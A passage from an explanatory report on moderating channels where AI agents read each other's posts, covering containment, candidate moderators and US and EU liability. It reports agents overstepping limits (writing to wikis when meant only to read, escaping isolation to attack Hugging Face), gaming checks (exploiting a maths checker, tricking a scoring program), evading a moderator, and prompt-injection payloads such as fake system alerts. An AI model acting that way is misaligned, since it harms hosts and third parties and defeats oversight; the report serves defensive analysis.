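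The amount of inherited work mattered less than whether it ended in a definite action. Wu and colleagues cut the frozen histories at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. DeepSeek did no harm at any of these points, but it timed out or left the job unresolved in all 60 shortened runs, so it hadn't recovered. With the full history, its rate of harm was 85%. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of its 60 shortened runs, and in all six the history still ended with a complete tool call. If this holds more widely, a workflow could pass on an agent's findings but drop its pending actions, so that the next agent has to decide afresh what to do.

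These rates probably overstate the danger on a forum, because a stranger's post isn't normally presented as the reader's own half-finished work, although a handoff inside a company or a resumed session might be. The study also tested only one handoff of an exact copy. Wu and colleagues didn't measure d or whether the second agent would have passed the plan to a third, and they warn against calculating R₀ from their results.

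In a Google DeepMind experiment described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, a way of cheating spread through a group of agents. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. After nearly an hour, they had solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker. Every accepted solution went into a library that all the agents could read, so the trick went in too, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

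Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, five of them after hesitating. Another 62 never noticed, and 24 refused to cheat and defended the rules, for example by warning other agents or reporting the flaw. The reports went to a channel that nobody was watching in real time, and the agents could not dispute or remove solutions. A host that read such reports promptly would get some of the information that user reports give human platforms. This was one group on one kind of task, so 24 in 100 is not a reliable estimate of how many agents would report a scam on a forum.

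### What containment costs

Measures that slow the spread of harmful messages can slow useful ones too. In the invented example, the host could also lower R₀ from 1.2 to 0.8 by limiting every agent to two contacts instead of three, but this would remove a third of the honest exchanges. An agent trained to distrust its colleagues may ignore a correct warning. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), an earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues, examined malicious instructions that spread over several steps and found that defences against the spread can also impair collaboration.

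How much a measure disrupts agents' work depends on how selective it is. Isolating only the affected agents lets the others keep working, but the host has to identify them first, and a false alarm cuts off an honest agent. Requiring fresh permission before an agent spends money, deletes files or takes any other consequential action doesn't interrupt ordinary conversation. Wu and colleagues favour this approach because an inherited plan may contain good information but doesn't carry the owner's authority. They haven't tested how well it works.

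Review by other agents may also help. Wu and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which teams coped better with faulty members when agents could challenge one another's output or when an inspector read their messages. But an inspector takes time and money, which are easier to justify for a company's payment system than for small talk on a forum.

### OpenAI's agents on public wikis

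The best-documented case of agents adapting to a moderator involved no attacker. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI had given timed web-research tasks exchanged answers on public wikis. They were supposed only to read the web, but found a way to write to it.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents made test edits on a wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers, on 24 May. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June they had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in a predictable order, and they made backup copies that the moderator would reach last. One agent left a notice telling the others which copy to use if the page vanished. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from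 a last burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July.

The agents did this to finish their tasks. Willison infers from their messages that they were short of time and left answers to help one another. Clark quotes the investigators, the Nightingale Collective, who say the agents communicated "primarily to help them succeed at their task". In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the investigators, calls the agents "hyper-focused on succeeding at their tasks", but also reports that they impersonated the site's owners and shared ways around their restrictions. The agents lacked malice, so a moderator who looked for it would have misread them, but excusing them for that reason would still have left the wiki full of their notes.

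The investigators rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found roughly 17,000 posts there and 1,000 on other sites. The posts came under more than 3,700 names, some of which referred to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The names and addresses don't prove who ran the agents, because anyone can choose a name and many companies rent computers from Azure. Visits from OpenAI's network are stronger evidence. They began on 21 June and looked like a person browsing, and the editing stopped the next day. The investigators concluded that OpenAI had probably found the agents and shut them down. The timing is consistent with that, but the tasks may simply have ended.

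OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. It acknowledged that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised a framework. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI didn't say in the statement when it had learned of the episode. Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, but didn't confirm when it had received it.

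The delay mattered to other hosts because the operators of similar wikis had no particular reason to search their logs until the investigators published on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the main activity ended. Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one new site after another. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues".

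It is unclear how the agents came to choose the same wiki. De Marzo and colleagues found that copying explains much of what the agents did once they were there, but it does not explain how the first ones arrived. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. Wu and colleagues add that the agents may have had similar inputs, found the site independently or had another channel nobody knew about. To see whether such hidden channels are plausible, they examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. In one, the default settings allowed two supposedly separate test environments to exchange information, and a stricter network setting prevented it. They had no access to OpenAI's systems, so this shows only that a hidden channel is possible.

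DSEWiki's moderator could have stopped most of the edits without reading them. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE, and in the worst week it received nearly 1,900 a day. A limit of 50 edits a day for the whole site would have blocked about 97% of them, regardless of their content or which of the 3,700 names they were made under. It would hardly have affected honest editors. A busy forum can't use such a crude limit, and a limit on one wiki wouldn't have kept the agents from trying another one.

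### Cheap and costly changes

The wiki agents could change names, pages and sites with almost no effort, but they all had the same owner. Other senders can also change some things easily and not others, and a technique is more likely to keep working if it relies on things they can't easily change. The table compares the main techniques on this point. "Experiment" means that someone tested the entry, and "reasoning" means that it follows from how the technique or the abuse works.

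| Technique | Cheap change and its effect | Basis | Harder to change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | New wording often gets past it | Experiment | The action sought | Reasoning |
| Exact hash | Any edit breaks the match | Reasoning | Nothing that the hash records | Reasoning |
| Semantic fingerprint | New wording had little effect in a static test | Experiment | The request's meaning | Reasoning |
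| Clustering by text | Varied personas made messages less alike | Experiment | A shared destination | Reasoning |
| Coordination detection by timing | Spreading posts over hours cut detection to about chance | Experiment | A shared target | Reasoning |
| Account sanctions | A new account escapes the ban if accounts are free | Reasoning | The owner | Reasoning |
| Questioning | Feigned innocence didn't lower recall | Experiment | What the agent has already posted | Experiment |

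The experiments mostly test easy changes, because researchers can simply ask a model to reword a text or spread out its posts. None of these studies measured how hard it is for a real sender to find a new destination for stolen data or a new identity for an owner. The last entry in the table is based on the earlier version of Bot-Mod and holds better for agents that had written posts than for those that had only commented.

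Attackers can't easily change the action a message asks for, because that action is the purpose of the attack. However a thief words the message, the theft works only if the victim's agent sends a file, reveals a key or makes a payment. The owner's software is better placed than the host to check that action, for example by asking the owner before paying a new recipient. Requests to install programs are difficult even for the owner's software to check.

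Stolen data has to end up somewhere the thief can read it. If the host blocks a web address, the thief can register another, so blocking makes an attack harder but doesn't end it. The host also can't sensibly block a popular file-sharing service that honest agents use. Sometimes the destination is the forum itself, as with the fake system alert posted on Moltbook to get agents to reply with secrets. The host controls that destination, so it can scan replies for anything that looks like a password or key and hold those replies back before anyone else reads them, even if it didn't recognise the post that prompted them as malicious.

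Owners are the hardest to replace, provided the host can identify them. On DSEWiki, a German wiki, a moderator deleted pages for nearly three weeks without stopping the agents. If the investigators are right, OpenAI then stopped nearly all of them within about a day. That worked because OpenAI did not want its agents to fill the wiki with test answers. An owner who had set the agents to spam the site would have ignored a notice from the moderator, and the moderator would then have had to keep that owner out under every new name.

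## Who should run the moderation

The volunteer who looked after DSEWiki noticed OpenAI's agents early but had no way to stop them. OpenAI could stop them, but its first recorded visit to the wiki came four weeks after the agents began posting there. On agent channels, the party that sees an abuse often isn't the one that can end it. The table compares six possible moderators by their ability to see abuse, their ability to end it, what they stand to gain or lose by acting, and whom they answer to.

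| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | Gain or loss from acting | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agent and its owner | What the agent reads, may do and does | Any action by that agent | Safer files and money, but less convenience | People the agent harms, and the host |
| Host | Posts, votes and accounts on its own channel | Posts and accounts on that channel | A more usable forum, but fewer accounts to advertise | Users, courts and regulators |
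| Model developer | Use of the models it runs itself, across many channels | Bad habits of its models, and customers' access to them | A better reputation, but also evidence of its own faults | Customers, courts and regulators |
| Makers of frameworks and protocols | Usually no traffic | Unsafe defaults | More trust, but a less convenient product | Users, contributors and member companies |
| Shared clearing house | What its members report | Nothing directly, since members act on its warnings | More members if its warnings are good, fewer if they are wrong | Its members |
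| Public regulator | Records it can demand, mostly after the harm | Company practices, through orders and fines | Public trust, but blame for censorship or inaction | Courts and the legislature |

The Frontier Model Forum also divides responsibility among several parties and advises matching each party's duties to what it controls. It is harder to decide who must act first and who is liable if nobody acts.

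### The case for the host

The host sees every message on its channel and can remove a harmful one for all readers, while an agent owner can protect only their own agents. If the job should go to whoever can prevent the most harm with the least effort, the host should moderate.

The first premise holds only for what passes through the channel. Platformer quotes a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attack can arrive in harmless-looking pieces, which an agent may save to its memory and combine later. The host may have seen every piece, but the agent combines them on its owner's computer. Most of the damage also happens outside the channel. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that whoever hijacks an agent may gain all the access it already had, for example to an inbox or a calendar, which the host cannot see.

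Removing a message for everyone works only if the host acts quickly. On Moltbook, a post left the "new" feed within ten minutes, so a host that waited for complaints would act after many readers had already seen the post. To act in time, the host would have to hold each post until a program had checked it, which would also delay harmless posts, though perhaps only by seconds.

The host's interests are mixed. Spam drives honest owners away, but a large number of registered agents is good publicity, even if a script registered many of them.

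Some of the arguments for having the host moderate still hold despite these objections. Only the host has the full record of votes, posting times and registrations, so nobody else can deal with floods and fake accounts. The host also created the risk by inviting agents to read one another's posts. Platformer observes that mainstream social networks, for all the harm they do, had never opened a channel for spreading malware to their users' devices.

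### A message board nobody ran

Some channels have no host to moderate them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message.

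OpenAI operated the store, so it was technically the host. But the store was there to supply software, and nobody had approved a message board on it or appointed a moderator. The agents made some rules, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work. These rules served the group's main project, tricking the test's scoring program, and did nothing to protect outsiders. When some of the agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

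Readers who share the sender's goal are poor moderators. An outsider would have seen more easily what was wrong, because about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Finding the board would have been harder. A company that runs thousands of isolated agents could look for data that one agent leaves and another picks up, without needing to understand the messages.

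OpenAI was the developer, owner and accidental host, so outsiders depended on its cooperation to find out what had happened. It invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate and gave them over a thousand transcripts. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their decisions about editing and redactions. The Decoder reports that METR, the organisation behind the investigation, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

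### What agents and their owners can filter

The argument for having the owner run the moderation is that the owner sets the agent's permissions, and whether a message is dangerous depends on what the agent reading it can do. The owner is therefore best placed to say which requests the agent should refuse, and has a good reason to care, since the files and money at risk are usually the owner's.

However, the owner is seldom watching when a message arrives, so the agent has to do most of the filtering. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) tested how well agents do this. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had access to email, a chat server and a virtual computer.

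One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook. The notice contained encoded instructions telling other agents to send identifying details to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, described it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. It also rejected similar instructions in an image and more than 14 variations of a request that used fake administrator tags. By refusing to post the notice, the agent protected every agent that might have read it, which is part of the work a host would otherwise have to do.

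Agents did worse when the sender seemed to have authority. A researcher posing as the owner of an agent, Ash, invented an emergency and told Ash to spread an accusation against a named person as widely as possible. Ash complied, and lab members were asking about its message within minutes. Ash couldn't post the accusation on Moltbook, but only because the forum had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

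A researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to each move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later summarised their work in a shared chat, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their file systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. Mira had already moved the file by then, but the warning could have kept Mira from complying with the next request.

Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. In another test, Doug and Mira rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's chat account. They were right, but they checked by asking that same account, which a real impostor would have controlled. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

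Shapira and colleagues ran these tests as single cases and didn't record every failed attack, so we can't estimate from their results how often agents would stop a harmful message. Having owners approve risky actions would catch some of the failures, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that some people click through approval requests without paying attention. Owners also have less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as people who read a hijacked agent's posts.

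### Moltbook's terms of service

Terms of service can make owners responsible for harm their agents cause. Moltbook originally had only five rules, which, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, made agents responsible for the content they posted and expected owners to monitor and manage their agents. Because an agent has no money and is not a legal person, victims had nobody to hold responsible under this rule.

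Days after Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the site replaced these rules with formal terms. AiNews quotes the clause that makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* adds that this applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise". DigitalToday reports that the terms also disclaim any guarantee that agents' posts are reliable, which matters more on a forum where readers may act on those posts.

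The new rule is closer to how regulators have treated people who blame their software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system used by the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, reasoning that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

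But the word "solely" can't settle every case. Suppose someone reports a Moltbook post that contains a payload, the post stays up another day, and an agent that reads it sends a scam to everyone in its owner's address book. The owner gave the agent access to the address book, the developer trained a model that obeyed the payload, and Meta left the post up. The scam's victims never agreed to Moltbook's terms, so those terms don't prevent them from suing any of the three.

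Reed and colleagues would hold the user of an AI system primarily responsible, but would also hold others accountable according to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent the harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly on liability for the actions of autonomous agents. Courts have instead applied older rules on products, negligence and contracts by analogy, with inconsistent results.

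### Developers and framework makers

The case for having model developers moderate is that the same few models run on many channels. If a developer trains its model to ignore a type of payload, every agent that uses the new version is safer, whether it reads forums, emails or work files. A developer that hosts its own models can also cut off a customer it catches running a spam campaign.

This works only for models that the developer runs. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Even when developers run the model themselves, they lack some relevant information. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Users have that knowledge, but may be unaware of the weaknesses.

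Relying on a few developers would also make mistakes more uniform. Reed and colleagues warn that AI systems for monitoring content could converge on the same wrong standard for what to allow. If every forum used the same model, a harmless security warning could disappear from all of them, whereas different filters might leave it up on some.

Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid close monitoring. According to Reed and colleagues, a company that monitors closely collects evidence that it knew about a problem, whereas one that monitors little can plead ignorance. The EU's revised product liability rules partly counteract this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the rules, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, cover software and AI systems and make producers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a claimant shows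 damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding records, but may do less to make them keep records in the first place.

The maker of an agent framework such as OpenClaw doesn't need to see any traffic, because it can build checks into the software. The Frontier Model Forum considers the harness, the software that connects a model to its memory and tools, a natural place for monitoring and enforcement because an agent's actions pass through it. For example, some systems automatically open only web addresses that are already publicly indexed. A default like this might have prevented many of the visits in Zenity's link experiment, if Zenity's page wasn't indexed.

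Owners can switch such defaults off, and a framework that asks for permission too often may lose users to one that doesn't. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own instruction files, so a check is safer if it is kept where the agent can't edit it.

The makers of protocols such as A2A can't remove messages either, but they could add a standard way to record where a message's text came from, which would help every other candidate.

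### Hosts' liability in the United States

A host's willingness to moderate depends partly on whether people can sue it over what agents post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main United States law on this question. It generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", meaning a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating that information. It also protects moderation done in good faith.

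The law firm Morrison & Foerster's *Social Links* argues that this definition is awkward for Moltbook. Software isn't obviously a "person or entity", so someone suing the site could say that the posts have no other provider and that the platform itself produces them. Moltbook could reply that agents function like independent users.

Moltbook seems to have the better argument for most posts, because agents are generally run by their owners, who are people. Villanueva (2026) writes in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that a platform's claim to immunity is strongest when a user creates something with an outside AI tool and then posts it. An OpenClaw agent's post is similar, except that the agent's owner may never have seen it. A court might therefore have to decide whether an owner who only switched an agent on is responsible for creating what it wrote.

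The host has a weaker claim to immunity for agents it runs itself, which may include many of the agents that *MoltGraph* linked to the Twitter handle of Moltbook's creator. The host's instructions could matter too. In a case Villanueva describes, the housing website Roommates.com lost protection for discriminatory questions it required users to answer, but kept it for a blank box where they could write anything. Moltbook's heartbeat file suggested posting when an agent had something to share, which is closer to the blank box. A file that told agents to promote a particular cryptocurrency would be closer to the required questions.

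Lawyers disagree more sharply about text that a company's own chatbot generates. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Chris Cox, a co-author of Section 230, as saying that a company has immunity only for content it did not help create. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Fortune (2025) that immunity often still applies when AI only extracts quotes or snippets, but that the law wasn't meant to cover what platforms generate themselves. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) takes the opposite view. This dispute affects the developers of agents' models more directly than it affects forum hosts.

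In Hiroki's account of a panel discussion, a panellist named Miers argues that denying protection to AI systems in general could also indirectly affect how platforms rank, sort and edit other people's posts. Courts already disagree about ranking. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), one federal appeals court protected Facebook's recommendation algorithms in 2019, while another refused in 2024 to protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a child. A forum that selects posts for each agent may therefore face more legal risk than one that lists the newest posts first.

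Using AI to moderate seems legally safer. Crowell & Moring cites a 2024 ruling by a federal court in California that X didn't lose its Section 230 immunity by moderating with AI. But Section 230 may not last. Morrison & Foerster describes a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham that would end it two years after the bill becomes law.

### Hosts' duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts, though the Berlin research institute HIIG describes its protection as narrower than that of Section 230. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a host isn't liable for illegal content it stores for a user unless it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. Hosts have no general duty to search for illegal content, and they don't lose their protection by searching voluntarily.

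A host could comply with these rules and still leave agents exposed. If it removes a payload an hour after receiving a report, a court might well consider that quick enough, but on Moltbook many agents would already have read the post. Some payloads may also be legal. A post that tries to steal passwords is probably illegal, but one that tells agents to upvote it may only break the forum's own rules.

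The Act also does not protect a host when a user acts under the host's authority or control. A host would therefore probably be liable for agents it runs itself, as in the United States.

According to Villanueva, very large platforms must also assess "systemic risks" from the design and operation of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties suit agent forums well, because the danger comes partly from design choices such as telling agents to fetch new posts on a timer. But the duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Moltbook had only 2.9 million registered agents in June, so it would fall below the threshold even if agents counted as users. Villanueva adds that the Act leaves it unclear when a risk becomes systemic.

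A developer may also have a host's duties. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the Act, partly because it stores what users type and the customised versions they create. The trade publication Forkast goes further, holding the platform legally responsible for the systemic effects of the agents it hosts. That is a broad reading of a duty to assess and reduce risks, and it would still not cover agents that people run on their own computers.

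### Appeals for wrongly flagged agents

Whoever moderates will sometimes punish an honest agent. Longterm Wiki's *EU Digital Services Act* reproduces the European Commission's summary of users' rights in such cases. A platform that removes content must explain why, and the user can appeal to the platform or to an outside body that settles disputes. Users under the Act are people and organisations, so these rights belong to an agent's owner, not the agent. The Act also exempts small companies from the rules on appeals, so a hobbyist's forum might owe owners only an explanation.

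An agent could write and file an appeal for its owner within seconds. This would be convenient, but spammers could then contest every removal with no effort, and a hijacked agent might ask the host to restore the post that carries the malicious payload. The host could accept appeals drafted by agents but act on them only after the owner confirms them through a separate route, such as email.

Appeals could still take a lot of work. The detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 2,100 of 43,000 posts in a day. If the owners of one in ten appealed and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 17.5 hours of human work a day. A host that can't staff this should remove fewer posts automatically, perhaps by hiding doubtful ones from agents while leaving them visible to people.

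A second program would decide appeals more cheaply, but it might repeat the first program's mistakes, especially if both use the same model. Under the Act, platforms that must offer appeals can't decide them by automated means alone. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, which reproduces part of the Act and its recitals, adds that users should be able to choose a way of contacting a service that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

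Explanations can also help abusers, because a spammer who is told exactly what a detector reacted to can change it. An honest owner mainly needs to know which post the host removed, which rule it broke, and whether the decision came from a person, a detector or a shared list. The host can provide all of this without revealing the detector's score or threshold.

### Private channels

To moderate direct messages, someone has to read them or at least scan them with software. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents' behaviour without compromising users' privacy as an unsolved research problem. A host that stores private messages to scan them also creates something worth stealing, as the exposure of private conversations on Moltbook showed.

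The receiving owner's software is a better place for the check. It has to read the message anyway, so checking it there doesn't expose it to anyone new, and the check still works if the message is encrypted on its way through the host. The software can also consider what the agent is allowed to do. But each owner sees only their own messages, so 500 owners could each block one copy of an attack without anyone noticing the campaign.

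The host can notice some campaigns without reading the messages. For example, it can slow down a new account that contacts 500 agents in ten minutes. Recipients could also report suspicious messages, with their owners' consent. Sharing only fingerprints of the messages, as Microsoft's BinaryShield does between services, is another option, though nobody has shown that such fingerprints can't reveal private text.

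Moderation is simpler for messages inside a single company, because the company is both host and owner. It can scan every handoff without involving an outsider. But its employees and customers may have put personal information in those messages, so the company should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

### Shared lists

The argument for a clearing house is that an attacker can use many channels at once, while each host sees only its own. If the first host to find a payload warns the others through the clearing house, they can block it before it reaches their readers.

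The argument depends on the warnings being correct and on hosts meaning the same thing by "harmful", and neither is certain. Agents on an internal company channel might legitimately use instructions that would be suspicious on a public forum. A mistake also does more damage on a shared list. If 20 forums block whatever is on the list, one wrong entry can silence an honest agent on all of them, and the agent's owner may have to appeal to each forum separately.

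Critics of shared databases object most to their opacity. A list of hashes doesn't show what the original items were, so outsiders can't check whether the items belonged on it. Someone whose post is removed may not even learn that a shared list was involved, or who added the entry. Members could correct one another's mistakes, but GIFCT's members have rarely given feedback on its hashes.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the original terrorist videos or abuse images would spread them, and a public list of working payloads could help attackers. Independent auditors could still check the list's quality by examining a random sample of entries, including the original texts, and publishing the share that were wrong. Each entry could also record who added it, why, and when it expires. If an owner wins an appeal at one forum, the clearing house should pass the correction to all the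 others.

A clearing house that answers only to its members has little reason to accept audits, which cost money and could embarrass the companies that fund it. Members could commit to audits in the founding agreement. Large hosts could also refuse to use an unaudited list.

Sharing incident reports would be useful even without a common blocklist. After OpenAI's agents filled DSEWiki, for example, a short notice describing the signs could have prompted similar sites to search their logs weeks earlier.

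### What a regulator can add

A public regulator is too slow to judge individual posts, and doing so would mean deciding what people's agents may say. It is better suited to supervising the other candidates, because it can demand records and impose penalties. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the European Commission and national authorities share this supervision under the Digital Services Act.

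A regulator can require things that no one else can, such as disclosure. OpenAI has promised a framework for reporting incidents like the wiki episode, but a regulator could set a deadline for warning affected hosts and penalise companies that miss it. If the rules also required companies to keep records of what their agents do, companies would have less to gain from not knowing about incidents.

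Regulators will find it harder to learn from past incidents. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may not act the same way twice, so one failure is weak evidence of whether the same service, or a similar one, will fail that way again. Standards that don't depend on predicting an agent's behaviour may be more useful to regulators. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. Shapira and colleagues think it is an open question whether current agents can support such standards. OpenClaw's instructions identify an agent's owner, but the model can't reliably verify that a message comes from that person.
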